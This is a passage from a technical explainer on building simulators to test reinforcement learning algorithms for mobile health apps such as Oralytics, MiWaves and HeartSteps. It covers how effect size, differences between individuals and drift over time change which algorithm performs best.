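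Ignoring the signs probably contributed to this. Each person's weights are estimated from only 56 windows, so they are noisy. If a feature has no effect, its estimated weights scatter around zero, but the average of their absolute values is still positive. So the rule would give messages an effect even if none of the features mattered.

Trella and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range of plausible effects, but all four variants in their 2022 sweep were centred on the same average effect. It is therefore unclear whether the same candidate algorithm would perform best if messages added 5 seconds on average.

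### The MiWaves calibration

The MiWaves team did have data on messages, from an earlier study, SARA (Substance Use Research Assistant). Its app encouraged young people to fill in surveys about their substance use, and each day it sent a message with probability 0.5. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes how the team built simulated people from 42 of the 70 participants. The reward runs from 0, for ignoring the app, to 3, for completing a check-in and using or thinking about the app's suggestions. A separate model for each person gives the probability of each reward, with and without a message.

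To measure the effect in the fitted simulator, the team ran 500 simulated trials of the 42 people, again sending messages half the time. They fitted a regression to each trial, divided the average of its message terms by the standard deviation of the rewards, and averaged the results, which gave about 0.12. This is weak evidence that the SARA messages worked, because none of the message terms in a regression on the real data differed significantly from zero.

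The team wanted a low setting near 0.15 and a high one near 0.3, so they adjusted each person's message weights in three steps:

1. They gave the lowest weight to reward 0, so that a message always makes a person less likely to ignore the app.
2. They gave rewards 2 and 3 the same weight. SARA had not recorded whether people used the suggestions, and the team had turned half of the 2s into 3s at random.
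3. They multiplied all the weights by a constant.

With a multiplier of 1, the adjusted weights gave an effect of 0.18. Multipliers of 0.7 and 2.5 gave effects of about 0.15 and 0.3. The larger multiplier is 3.6 times the smaller one but only doubles the effect, probably because probabilities flatten as they approach 0 or 1. The team therefore had to find the multipliers by simulation.

In the eight environments that use the adjusted weights, a message never makes anyone more likely to ignore the app. This matches the team's belief that a message would never reduce engagement. Only the ninth environment, which keeps the fitted weights, can include people for whom that belief is wrong. The document also defines the effect size inconsistently, both as an average over the message terms and as the effect in one context, a morning after low engagement and recent cannabis use.

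The team tested 24 candidate algorithms in all nine environments, running 500 simulated trials of 120 people for each pairing, or 108,000 trials in total. Comparisons of the main design choices gave the same results at every effect size. For example, candidates that assumed a message has the same effect in every context consistently did best. The team expected this because the simulators were built on the same assumption. They still chose a model that lets the effect depend on context, since it reduced the reward only slightly.

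They also compared two versions of the S-shaped curve, and the steeper one performed better throughout. For a known effect of 0.15, the probability of sending a message is 0.68 with the steeper curve and 0.48 with the shallower one. At 0.3, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.68. This gives the steeper curve a built-in advantage in environments where messages always help. But it also leaves fewer decisions without a message for later analysis, and the team notes that it may consider statistical power when choosing the curve in future.

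### How much data an effect requires

A standard sample-size calculation shows why the difference between 0.15 and 0.3 matters. Suppose an analyst compares $n$ decisions with a message and $n$ without. If the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst will detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power) if it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting $d\sigma = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ gives

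$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

This comes to just under 698 observations per arm for an effect of 0.15, and just over 174 for an effect of 0.3. One MiWaves participant supplies 60 decision points, or 30 per arm if the app sends messages half the time. Detecting the smaller effect takes complete data from 24 participants, and detecting the larger one takes six. With one person's data, the effect would have to be about 0.72 to be detectable.

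An adaptive algorithm can act without a statistically significant result, but it may still conclude that helpful messages do harm. If the true effect is 0.15, there is a 28% chance that the effect estimated from one person's full month of data will be negative. If the true effect is 0.3, the chance is 12%. An algorithm that learns from each person separately is therefore often wrong about weak treatments, even at the end of the trial.

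The algorithm's choices can increase the number of observations required. If it sends messages with probability 0.8, few decisions without a message remain for comparison, and the total required rises by 56%.

The formula also ignores correlation within a person, which can raise or lower power. Each person receives messages at some decision points and not at others, so stable differences in how engaged people are partly cancel out. But all of a person's decisions also reflect how that person responds to messages, so 60 decisions from one person provide less information about the average effect than 60 from different people. If individual effects varied around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.15, power with 24 participants would fall from about 80% to about 69%.

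### Weak benefits and hidden costs

Multiplying the effect by a constant below 1 makes a treatment weaker, but a treatment can also be weak because its later harms offset part of its immediate benefit. Suppose a message raises the reward by 10 points today, but the annoyance it causes lowers later rewards by 4. The net effect is 6 points, the same as for a harmless message that adds 6. An algorithm that uses only the immediate reward would value the first message at 10 and send it too often.

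*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (October 2026) builds its variants around this distinction. The next ADAPT trial will use the HeartSteps app to send activity suggestions up to twice a day, six days a week, aiming to improve a weekly questionnaire score for how people feel about being active. In the simulator's benefit pathway, suggestions increase walking and how much people look forward to activity, which raises the score at the end of the week. In its burden pathway, suggestions can reduce how much people use the app, wear the tracker and complete check-ins. People then find the app less useful the following week, which reduces their activity and their score.

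The researchers created a weak-signal environment by strengthening the links in the burden pathway. For a strong signal, they strengthened the benefit pathway, mainly by multiplying the effects of suggestions on walking and on how much people look forward to activity. The algorithms keep the starting assumptions learned from the earlier trial, as they would in a real deployment, so in the weak environment they initially overestimate the benefit of suggestions.

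The researchers also measured the strength of the treatment effect differently from the MiWaves team. For each of the 28 people in the simulator, they trained a nearly ideal policy on 5,000 simulated runs and calculated how much it raised that person's total score compared with sending nothing. They divided this gain by the standard deviation of the person's total when the app sends nothing, then averaged over all 28 people. The result is roughly the most an algorithm could achieve over the whole study, so it is not comparable with the 0.15 and 0.3 in MiWaves, which describe the effects of single messages.

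The fitted simulator scored 0.479 on this measure. The two variants had targets of 0.2 and 0.8 and scored 0.275 and 0.813, so the weaker variant's score is over a third above its target.

They compared five versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm with sending suggestions at random half the time, in 200 simulated trials of 75 people over 36 weeks. At every strength of treatment effect, versions that gave next week's outcomes 90% of the weight of this week's did better than a version that gave them 50%. But the standard version was no better than random sending, even when the effect was strong. Up to 12 decisions share a single weekly score, so the algorithm cannot easily learn which suggestions helped.

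Only one version beat random sending. It divides the weekly score among the week's decisions according to what happened after each one, and gives credit when people find the app more useful. Its lead was small in the weak and fitted environments and clear in the strong one, and the researchers chose it for the trial. The strong environment may overstate this version's advantage, because it amplifies the immediate response to suggestions, which this version learns from. The lead might be smaller in an environment where the treatment effect was equally strong because suggestions caused less burden.

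### When strength changes the winner

In these sweeps, the strength of the treatment changed the size of the leads but hardly changed the ranking of the algorithms. An earlier HeartSteps study, *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did find a reversal. It simulated an algorithm that decides each day whether to send a walking suggestion and whether to send a survey asking how committed the person feels to being active. The survey helps the algorithm decide about the suggestion, but too many surveys reduce engagement with the app.

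The researchers varied how much the benefit of a suggestion depends on the person's commitment the day before. This differs from the average effect of a suggestion, which could be large even if commitment made no difference. They traced the effect through the steps people take in the 30 minutes after the suggestion to their commitment that same day, and divided it by the noise along that path. It averaged only 0.026 in the simulator fitted to 42 HeartSteps participants. Setting the coefficient for this effect to 0.5 or 0.8 raised the average to 0.119 or 0.191.

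They also varied the harm that a survey does, with average effects of zero, 0.010 and 0.039. They compared always sending the survey, never sending it, and letting the algorithm choose each day, and repeated each comparison 50 times. The best approach was:

| Effect that depends on commitment | Surveys do no harm | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (as fitted) | Always survey | Never survey | Never survey |
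| 0.119 | Always survey | Algorithm chooses | Never survey |
| 0.191 | Always survey | Algorithm chooses | Never survey |

The paper's text appears to swap the labels for the two levels of harm. The table follows the paper's results chart instead, which makes more sense because greater harm should favour fewer surveys.

In the middle column, the winner changes as the effect of commitment grows. When commitment barely affects whether a suggestion helps, knowing it rarely changes the decision, so even a slightly harmful survey is not worth sending. When the effect is stronger, the same suggestion may help a committed person and put off an uncommitted one, so learning which they are is worth the harm of the survey. In the right-hand column, the algorithm that chooses each day whether to send a survey falls behind at first because it has to learn that surveys are harmful. Later it gains faster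 than the one that never sends them, so a longer study might have changed the winner there too. If the researchers had used only the fitted simulator, they would have rejected selective surveys wherever surveys did any harm.

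## Varying differences between individuals

A message that adds 5 seconds of brushing on average may increase brushing by 5 seconds for everyone, or it may increase it by 20 for half the people and reduce it by 10 for the other half. A single rule for everyone suits only the population in which people respond alike.

Heterogeneity means differences between individuals in how they respond to the same treatment in the same context. The usual formula splits a person's effect into two parts:

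$$\beta_i = \beta + u_i,\qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the effect of a message on person $i$, $\beta$ is the population effect, and $u_i$ is a random draw for that person. The standard deviation of $u_i$, written $\tau$, measures how much the effect varies between people. If $\tau$ is zero, the effect is the same for everyone. Otherwise about two thirds of people have an effect within $\tau$ of the average. Statisticians call $u_i$ a random effect, and a model that contains both $\beta$ and $u_i$ a mixed-effects model. When the effect depends on context, each context weight has its own population value and a random draw for each person.

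### Baseline, size and sign

People also differ in their baseline, the reward they produce without any message. Some brush twice a day whatever the app does, and others skip every second evening. These differences matter little for choosing actions, because the algorithm only needs to know what a message adds, but they create noise when it learns from several people at once. The Oralytics and MiWaves algorithms use action centring to limit this problem. In their reward models, the effect weights multiply $A - \pi$ instead of $A$, where $A$ is 1 if the app sent a message and $\pi$ is the probability of sending one. Since chance decides whether $A - \pi$ is positive or negative, a poor model of someone's baseline does not bias the estimated effect.

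Differences in the size of the effect cost little either, as long as messages help everyone. A person who gains 0.05 standard deviations and one who gains 0.25 should both receive messages. The costly differences are those in sign, where a message helps one person and harms another. Suppose the average effect is 0.15:

| Heterogeneity ($\tau$) | People whom messages harm | Gain per decision if everyone gets messages | Gain if only those who benefit get them |
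|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.150 | 0.209 |

Tripling $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.3 makes perfect personalization about 20 times more valuable. With an average effect of 0.3, the same $\tau$ of 0.3 would leave only 16% of people worse off, so a designer has to consider $\tau$ relative to the average effect. If the reward also includes a penalty for each message, as in Oralytics, a person's effect has to exceed that penalty for a message to be worthwhile, so the size of the effect matters as well as its sign.

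Context explains some apparent differences between people. If messages only help after a day of poor brushing, people who often brush poorly will benefit more on average. A single model that includes yesterday's brushing can capture this without any other information about them. Heterogeneity in the formula refers to the differences that remain between people in the same context. These come from things the app cannot observe. Trella and colleagues give personality and family composition as examples. A variant with a larger $\tau$ can therefore also represent the case where the algorithm lacks an important context feature.

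### Three ways to simulate people who differ

The Oralytics and MiWaves teams fitted one model to each past participant and then drew simulated people from these models. This keeps real combinations of traits, such as a person who rarely opens the app and also ignores messages. However, with little data per person, the fitted models differ more than the people do. The MiWaves team had 825 complete records for 42 people, or about 20 each, and each person's model has 12 features for each of four reward levels. Even if a message had the same effect on everyone, simple estimates of that effect from 20 records per person would vary between people with a standard deviation of about 0.45 (where the noise has a standard deviation of 1).

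The MiWaves fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which reduces this false spread. But *reBandit* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which presents the algorithm's design, describes the individual models as overfit, partly to capture the noise. The method also cannot simulate anyone unlike the earlier participants. A simulated MiWaves trial has 120 people drawn from 42, so each real person appears about three times on average.

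The second method draws each person's effect from a distribution, as the Oralytics team did for its messages. The designer can then change $\tau$ while keeping the average effect fixed, and every simulated person is new. But the designer has to choose $\tau$, often without data on it. If the distribution is a single bell curve, the simulator can't represent clusters of similar people, and it gives an advantage to mixed-effects algorithms, which also assume a bell curve. If the program draws effects independently of baselines, it misses any link between them, such as a tendency for people who brush least to benefit most.

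Designers can also create distinct groups. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2021) did this in *IntelligentPooling*, using a simulator based on the first HeartSteps trial. They assigned each simulated person to one of two groups with equal probability. An activity suggestion was the better choice in 75% of the contexts that members of one group met, and in 25% for the other group. The algorithms had no access to group membership. This setup clearly tests whether an algorithm can detect differences in the sign of the treatment effect, but the designer has to invent the number of groups and the size of the difference between them, and can favor personalization by making that difference larger.

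### How much to learn from other people

An algorithm with no pooling learns from each person's data separately. With full pooling, it fits one model to everyone's data and applies it to all. Partial pooling has two main forms. The algorithm can divide people into small groups and fit one model per group, or it can use a mixed-effects model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population average.

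How far it should pull depends on $\tau$ and on the amount of data. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a person supplies 60 decision points, 30 with a message and 30 without. The estimate from that person's data alone has variance

$$v = \frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.067.$$

If the algorithm knows the population effect, the best estimate of the person's effect is a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the person's own data of

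$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}.$$

This weight is 0.13 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and 0.57 when $\tau$ is 0.3. Suppose the population effect is 0.15 but the estimate from one person's data is –0.25. With $\tau = 0.1$, the combined estimate is 0.10, so the algorithm attributes the negative result mostly to chance and keeps sending messages. With $\tau = 0.3$, the combined estimate is –0.08, and the algorithm starts to send fewer messages.

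The typical (root mean square) errors of the three approaches are:

| | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Full pooling | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Partial pooling with the best weight | 0.09 | 0.20 |

At the end of the 60 decision points, full pooling is more accurate than no pooling when $\tau$ is below 0.26. This threshold is 0.53 after 14 decision points and 0.17 after 140. Because rewards count from the first day, an algorithm that learns separately for each person has to make up for its early mistakes before the trial ends.

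Because $\tau$ is unknown in advance, a mixed-effects algorithm estimates it during the trial, usually by empirical Bayes, which chooses the values of $\tau$ and the noise variance that make the rewards observed so far most probable. The MiWaves algorithm starts with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every random effect, which it re-estimates weekly, and a noise variance of 0.85. It therefore begins close to the first column of the table and moves away from full pooling only if the data show that people differ. In the formula that Tomkins and colleagues derive for two people and one feature, both people get the same estimate from their combined data as $\tau$ falls to zero, and each person's estimate depends only on their own data as $\tau$ grows without limit.

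### Full pooling in the Oralytics sweep

The six candidates in the 2022 Oralytics sweep combined three levels of pooling (each person separately, groups of four, and all 72 people together) with two reward models, a linear regression and a zero-inflated Poisson model. In the four variants, the average brushing time in seconds, counting missed windows as zero, was:

| | Same effect, no drift | Same effect, drift | Different effects, no drift | Different effects, drift |
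|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate | 103.7 | 105.6 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| Linear, groups of four | 107.6 | 109.5 | 99.8 | 102.3 |
| Linear, all together | 109.0 | 111.2 | 101.3 | 104.0 |
| Poisson, separate | 107.2 | 109.4 | 100.0 | 102.6 |
| Poisson, groups of four | 108.2 | 110.2 | 100.5 | 103.0 |
| Poisson, all together | 108.4 | 110.5 | 100.8 | 103.4 |

The fully pooled linear model had the highest average in every variant, including those where people responded differently from one another. It also did best for the people who brushed least. In the variant where effects differed between people and there was no drift, the 25th percentile of people's averages was 69.8 seconds with full pooling and 65.6 seconds with separate learning.

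Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing data between people reduces noise and speeds up learning enough to outweigh the loss of personal detail. A rough calculation supports this. The reward has a standard deviation of 77 seconds, so an estimate of the message effect from one person's data has a standard error of about 41 seconds after one week, and still 13 seconds after ten weeks. Each message in these variants added roughly 40 seconds on average, so after a week the error was about as large as the effect.

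The size of the penalty for separate learning is harder to interpret because it depends so much on the reward model. It was 4 to 6 seconds with the linear model but only about one second with the Poisson model. The researchers think the Poisson model did worse overall because it has more parameters and needs more data. If that were the main reason, its disadvantage should have been largest when it learned from one person at a time, but there it beat the linear model by about three seconds.

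The linear model's prior may be responsible. It gives each regression weight a standard deviation of 5 around zero, which the paper calls uninformative. If the regression weights are in seconds, like the reward, this prior is very strong relative to one person's data. By the formula above, with 5 in place of $\tau$ and a standard error of 13, ten weeks of a person's data get a weight of only 0.13, and the estimated effect shrinks almost to zero. With data from 72 people, the weight is 0.91. The Poisson model works on logarithmic scales, where a standard deviation of 5 is very wide, so its prior hardly matters. Full pooling may therefore do better in the linear model partly because it overcomes a badly scaled prior.

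The groups of four also had a disadvantage that they might not have in the field, because the simulator draws their members at random. The team wanted to group people who join at about the same time. These people may be alike because they share a season and perhaps the same pandemic restrictions, and because staff get better at introducing people to the app as a study goes on. Despite the random grouping, in the variant where people responded differently and there was no drift, groups of four closed more than half of the gap between separate learning and full pooling.

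### Sweeps in which partial pooling won

*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* compares full pooling with a mixed-effects model in its sweep. The mixed-effects versions earned more than the fully pooled ones, both on average and among the quarter of people with the lowest rewards. The team's explanation is that the limits and the S-shaped curve force every algorithm to keep trying both actions, but only the mixed-effects model can use the resulting data to learn how people differ. The team chose the mixed-effects model for the trial.

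The *reBandit* experiments use the same 42 fitted people and show how large the advantage was. They cover 15 variants, with three strengths of treatment effect and five assumptions about how people tire of frequent messages. In the variants where nobody tires, the average total reward per person over 60 decision points was:

| Effect of a message | Mixed-effects model | Full pooling | Sending at random half the time |
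|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 128.54 | 127.78 | 127.83 |
| Low | 129.44 | 129.10 | 128.97 |
| High | 132.25 | 132.21 | 131.05 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.2, so the lead of 0.76 in the first row is real within the simulator, but it is only 0.6% of the total. With the fitted effects, the fully pooled algorithm did no better than a coin toss.

The lead falls to 0.34 and then to 0.04 as the effect grows. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to how they strengthened the treatment. Their procedure gives every simulated person a zero or positive effect, which makes people more alike, whereas a stronger treatment might make real people differ more. The MiWaves calibration multiplies everyone's weights by a constant, and a larger constant should widen the differences in effect size, at least until the probabilities level off. If the *reBandit* variants work the same way, the adjustment removes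 differences in sign, and the mixed-effects model loses its advantage as a result.

In the variants with the strongest tiring, the two learning algorithms again finished within 0.05 of each other, and both beat random sending by up to nine points. Sending fewer messages was better for nearly everyone in these variants, and a pooled model can learn that as well as any other model.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap widens as heterogeneity increases. This is a reasonable reading, but the researchers never varied heterogeneity on its own. They inferred it from the strength of the treatment and of the tiring, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of heterogeneity from the effects of those two strengths.

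Tomkins and colleagues tested the IntelligentPooling algorithm more directly. It is also a mixed-effects version of posterior sampling, and it first appeared in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020). They simulated 50 trials of 32 people in each of three populations: one in which everyone responded alike, one with the two groups described above, and one in which each person's effect came from a normal distribution. They compared the algorithm with full pooling, separate learning and Gang of Bandits, a method that needs a map of which people resemble one another. They built this map from the simulator's true settings and then blurred it, so Gang of Bandits had information that no real trial could supply.

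Full pooling did very well when people were alike and worse as they became more different. Separate learning was slow in every setting and came close to full pooling only in the normally distributed population. IntelligentPooling matched full pooling when people were alike and otherwise had the lowest regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices. Tomkins and colleagues reported that its regret was 26% lower than the state of the art.

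The population with two groups shows how well each algorithm told people apart. The table gives the share of decisions at which each group received an activity suggestion:

| | Group that usually benefits | Group that usually does not | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| Separate learning | 65% | 49% | 16 |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% | 23 |

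All four algorithms had to keep their probabilities of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. Within these limits, an algorithm given the best action in every context would send suggestions to the two groups about 63% and 28% of the time, a difference of 35 percentage points. IntelligentPooling achieved about two thirds of that difference. The simulator made this easier, because the simulated people differed in their overall response and in how location changed it, and the algorithm had random effects on those same two terms. In the field, it would have to find out which weights vary between people.

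Tomkins and colleagues then ran the algorithm for ten people in the second HeartSteps trial. Each could have had 450 decision points, but the app could use only about 23% of them, for instance because the person was already active. When the researchers fitted all three kinds of model to the resulting data, the estimates from the separate models had hardly moved from their starting values. The mixed-effects estimates differed between people. For one participant, they gave little sign of a benefit from suggestions, whereas full pooling might have sent too many. The pilot showed that the software works in a live trial, but it had only ten people and no comparison group, so it could not test whether personalization helped them.

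### Why the sweeps disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which algorithms each study compared. The 2022 Oralytics sweep had no mixed-effects model, and its partial pooling grouped users without regard to similarity. The MiWaves team never simulated separate learning because they judged it infeasible with 30 days of data per person. Full pooling beat separate learning in the Oralytics simulations, and a mixed-effects model beat full pooling in the MiWaves simulations. These results are compatible, and the IntelligentPooling experiments, which compared all three approaches, found roughly that order in populations whose members differed.

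The Oralytics team derived both the average effect and $\tau$ from people's average absolute weights. These averages are never negative, and because each covers four features, their standard deviation is much smaller than their mean. If a person's four weights were independent draws from a normal distribution around zero, the mean would be about 2.6 times the standard deviation, and only one simulated person in 250 would draw a negative effect. The real share depends on the fitted weights, but it is probably small. Effects in these variants would therefore differ a lot in size but almost never in sign, and full pooling loses least in that case.

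In MiWaves, by contrast, the fitted effects were close to zero on average and were estimated from about 20 records per person. Many simulated people would have had negative effects, some only because of noise in the fitting. This noise makes the simulated population more varied than the real one, which favours the mixed-effects model.

Trella and colleagues warned that their variants might be too similar, and planned new ones with more heterogeneity and less noise, where separate learning should have its best chance. The IntelligentPooling results suggest that separate learning will find it hard to beat full pooling. It did not do so in those simulations even though each simulated person stayed for ten weeks, which would be about 350 decision points at HeartSteps' rate of five a day.

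The simulator's variants changed the average benefit of the messages as well as how much their effects differed between people. Without drift, the best candidate averaged 109.0 seconds when everyone had the same effect and 101.3 when effects differed. People who get no messages average about 78 seconds, so the benefit fell by a quarter, although the individual effects were centred on the same value. One likely cause is the 180-second cap on the reward, which cuts off some of the gains for the people who respond most.

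A cleaner test would hold the average benefit fixed and change only $\tau$, with one level at zero and one high enough that messages harm a sizeable minority. Designers know each simulated person's true effect, so they can check that minority directly. The 25th percentile of rewards is a poor substitute because it reflects the people who brush least, who are not necessarily the people whom messages harm.

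## Varying change over time

People's behaviour and their responses to an app both change during a trial. Designers often call all such change drift, but the term covers several processes, and an adaptive algorithm can track only some of them.

In context drift, some contexts become more or less common, as when people spend more evenings away from home in summer. A contextual bandit handles this well if it observes the context and models it correctly, because its estimate for each context remains valid. In baseline drift, the baseline reward changes, for example because people lose interest in a new toothbrush. A bandit can handle this if it separates the baseline from the effect of a message. In effect drift, the effect of a message changes. A bandit can track this only if it gives recent data more weight or includes time among its context features.

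Delayed effects arise from the algorithm's own actions. For example, frequent messages this week can make people less responsive next week. A contextual bandit can adjust once responses have weakened, but it cannot account for that later loss when choosing how many messages to send.

These processes can look alike in the data. Trella and colleagues point out that unobserved factors, such as a new wave of a pandemic or growing tiredness with an app, can make the reward appear to vary with time. It is also hard to tell whether an effect fades with time or with the number of messages. If an earlier study sent messages half the time, a person had received about 15, give or take three, after 30 decision points, so the number of messages rose almost in step with time. The distinction matters because an app should send messages early if the effect fades with time, but space them out if the effect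 recovers during pauses. Designers should simulate both unless earlier data settle the question.

### Baseline drift and unequal allocation

Baseline drift can mislead an algorithm that compares plain averages. Suppose an online shop tests two page layouts, and layout A always earns £0.10 more per visitor than layout B. Visitors spend £2.10 with A and £2.00 with B on Saturday, but only £1.10 and £1.00 on Monday. The algorithm gives each layout 500 visitors on Saturday, then gives A 900 of Monday's 1,000 visitors because A did better. Over both days, A averages £1.46 per visitor and B averages £1.83. The better layout looks worse because most of its visitors came on Monday, when all visitors spent less.

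Action centring avoids this error. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum (A-\pi)\,R}{\sum (A-\pi)^2},$$

where $A$ is 1 for visitors who get layout A and $\pi$ is the probability of getting it. Saturday adds 25 to the top and 250 to the bottom, and Monday adds 9 and 90. The estimate is 34/340, or exactly £0.10.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested how adaptive methods cope with drift that occurred in real experiments. Their software package, *AExGym*, simulates experiments that change their allocation only a few times, and includes 241 settings based on experiments at the online fashion retailer ASOS. With 100,000 people in each batch, every adaptive method they tested was worse at identifying the best option than dividing people equally throughout.

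Infrequent updating explains part of this failure. Posterior sampling also did worse than equal allocation when it updated in batches of 10,000, but did much better than equal allocation when it updated after every person. The tests measured how well each method identified the best option at the end, but a health app also needs good results during the trial. Still, the findings are a good reason to include fixed randomization among the candidates in any drifting environment.

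### An effect that fades

Suppose a message initially raises the reward by 0.3 standard deviations, and this effect falls in a straight line to zero at decision point 60, the end of the trial. Each message carries a penalty of 0.1. The effect at decision point $t$ is $0.3 - 0.005t$, which equals the penalty at $t = 40$, so the app should stop sending messages at that point.

An algorithm that weights all past data equally estimates the average effect so far, $0.3 - 0.0025t$. This estimate is still 0.15 when the trial ends and would not fall to 0.1 until decision point 80, so the algorithm never stops sending. Stopping at decision point 40 would gain a total of about 4 standard deviations per person, compared with about 3 from sending to the end.

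A sliding window keeps only the most recent data. The table compares the estimates, leaving out noise, when the window covers the last 14 decision points, or one week:

| Decision point | True effect | Estimate from all data | Estimate from the last 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.135 |
| 47 | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.035 |

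The window's estimate lags behind the true effect by half the window's length, so the algorithm stops at decision point 47. The delay causes a total loss of about 0.12, compared with about 1 for the algorithm that never stops.

Discounting keeps all the data but reduces the weight of each observation by a constant factor at every decision point. A factor of 0.867 gives the same lag as the 14-point window, and also the same amount of noise. (Reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor to set the weight of future rewards, which is a different quantity.)

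Forgetting data makes the estimate noisier. Suppose 120 people start together, half of all decisions include a message, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1. With a window of $w$ decision points, the expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

$$(0.0025\,w)^2 + \frac{4}{120\,w}.$$

This is smallest when $w$ is about 14. With data from only one person, the 120 becomes 1 and the best window is 68 decision points, which is longer than the trial. An algorithm that learns from each person separately should therefore keep all its data, even though the effect is fading.

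When nothing drifts, a window does worse than using all the data. Suppose the effect stays at 0.15, so that each message has a net benefit of 0.05. Messages stop wrongly if the estimate falls below 0.1. At the end of the trial, this happens about 2% of the time with all the data and about 15% of the time with only the last 14 points. Over the whole trial, the window loses roughly 0.2 more per person, out of a possible gain of 3. In the fading example it saves about 0.9 before noise, so a designer who thinks the two cases equally likely should prefer the window.

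This calculation assumes that everyone starts on the same day. If people join in different weeks, as in Oralytics, and the effect fades with each person's time in the study, the latest week of data mixes newcomers with people who are about to finish. Using only recent data helps with changes that affect everyone at once, such as a change of season, but not with this fading. Adding each person's day in the study to the model of the effect solves the problem and lets later participants benefit from earlier ones' data. However, at the latest day observed, a fitted line has about twice the standard error of an overall average. A straight line also fits badly if the effect drops quickly and then levels off.

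### Drift in published sweeps

The four MiWaves environments with a fading effect resemble the example because the multiplier on the message effect shrinks linearly. Two start with a low or a high effect, and the other two start with different effects in the morning and evening. In *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, candidates that relearned the effects daily beat those that did all their learning weekly in all nine environments, so the decay did not change that ranking.

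These environments were a weak test of how algorithms handle drift. The MiWaves reward does not penalize sending a message, and the team designed the effect never to fall below zero. Sending is therefore at least as good as not sending until the last day, so an algorithm that misses the decay loses no reward. None of the 24 candidates gave recent data more weight, so the sweep also could not have shown a benefit from doing so. A more useful variant would let the effect fall until messages were no longer worth sending.

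The Oralytics team added drift by including the day of the study in the simulator's model of both the baseline and the message effect. The algorithms' models do not include change over time. Drift did not change how the six candidate algorithms ranked by average reward, whether messages affected everyone equally or differently. It raised each algorithm's average by 1.9 to 2.8 seconds. In the fitted simulators, drift adds about 2.7 seconds when no messages are sent, so it seems to have changed people's ordinary brushing much more than the benefit of the messages.

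The direction of the drift is also unusual. The formulas published by Trella and colleagues appear to give every feature of the message effect, including the day, the same positive weight. If so, messages increase brushing time more as the trial goes on, the opposite of what would happen if people tired of them, and no environment in the sweep requires an algorithm to learn to send fewer messages.

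*RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shift in customers' preferences using records of about 200,000 marketing emails that offered a deal for extending a service contract. The researchers fitted one reward model to the real records and another to a copy in which they moved half of the successes to randomly chosen emails. This kept the overall success rate the same but changed which offers worked for whom.

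Rewards follow the altered model for the first 45 simulated days, shift linearly to the real model over the next 15, and follow the real model until day 150. All the algorithms learn from a window of the latest 4,500 decisions, or 45 days. When the transition ends on day 60, two thirds of the window still comes from before it began, and the last data from the transition leave the window on day 105.

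The algorithms predict rewards with a series of small decision trees. Some use a fixed number of trees, while others stop adding trees when predictions on held-out data stop improving. Without drift, all the methods performed about equally well in the full simulation. With drift, the models that stopped early adapted faster. During the transition, the old and new data conflicted, so these models stopped sooner and committed less strongly to any one offer. Extra random exploration added little or nothing. Because there was no comparison without the window, the results don't show what the window itself contributed.

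### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi (2014) worked out how much reward an algorithm must lose when rewards drift. They set a budget $V$ for the total change. At each step, they take the largest change in any action's average reward, and the sum of these changes over the trial may not exceed $V$. They measure regret against someone who always knows which action is currently best. With $K$ actions and $T$ decisions, no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

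$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

If a trial becomes eight times longer but the total drift stays the same, the unavoidable regret grows fourfold, compared with about 2.8 times when nothing drifts. An algorithm that regularly discards what it has learned and starts again comes close to this minimum. If the total drift grows in proportion to the length of the trial, so does the regret, and a longer trial does not lower the average regret per decision.

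The formula describes the worst case and leaves out a constant, so it cannot predict the loss in a trial with 60 decisions. The budget also includes changes that don't alter the right decision. In the fading example, two thirds of the budget is the fall from 0.3 to 0.1, when sending is always the better choice.

Yueyang Liu, Xu Kuang and Benjamin Van Roy argue in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) that the usual definition of drift, a change in average reward over time, can classify the same people as both drifting and stable. Suppose a message helps or harms depending on a person's mood, which changes at random every day. If the description includes mood, the average reward changes daily and the variation budget is huge, but if mood counts as noise, the average reward stays constant. Under the first description, regret penalizes an algorithm for failing to predict random changes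 in mood. Liu and colleagues also argue that the definition has led researchers to design algorithms that explore too much. Simulation designers can avoid penalizing algorithms for unpredictable changes by comparing them with the best rule that uses only information available at the time.

### Messages that weaken later messages

The HeartSteps simulator of Liao and colleagues represents the burden of suggestions with a running tally of recent ones. The tally approaches 20 if the app sends a suggestion at every decision point. After the suggestions stop, it halves in about 14 decision points, or just under three days.

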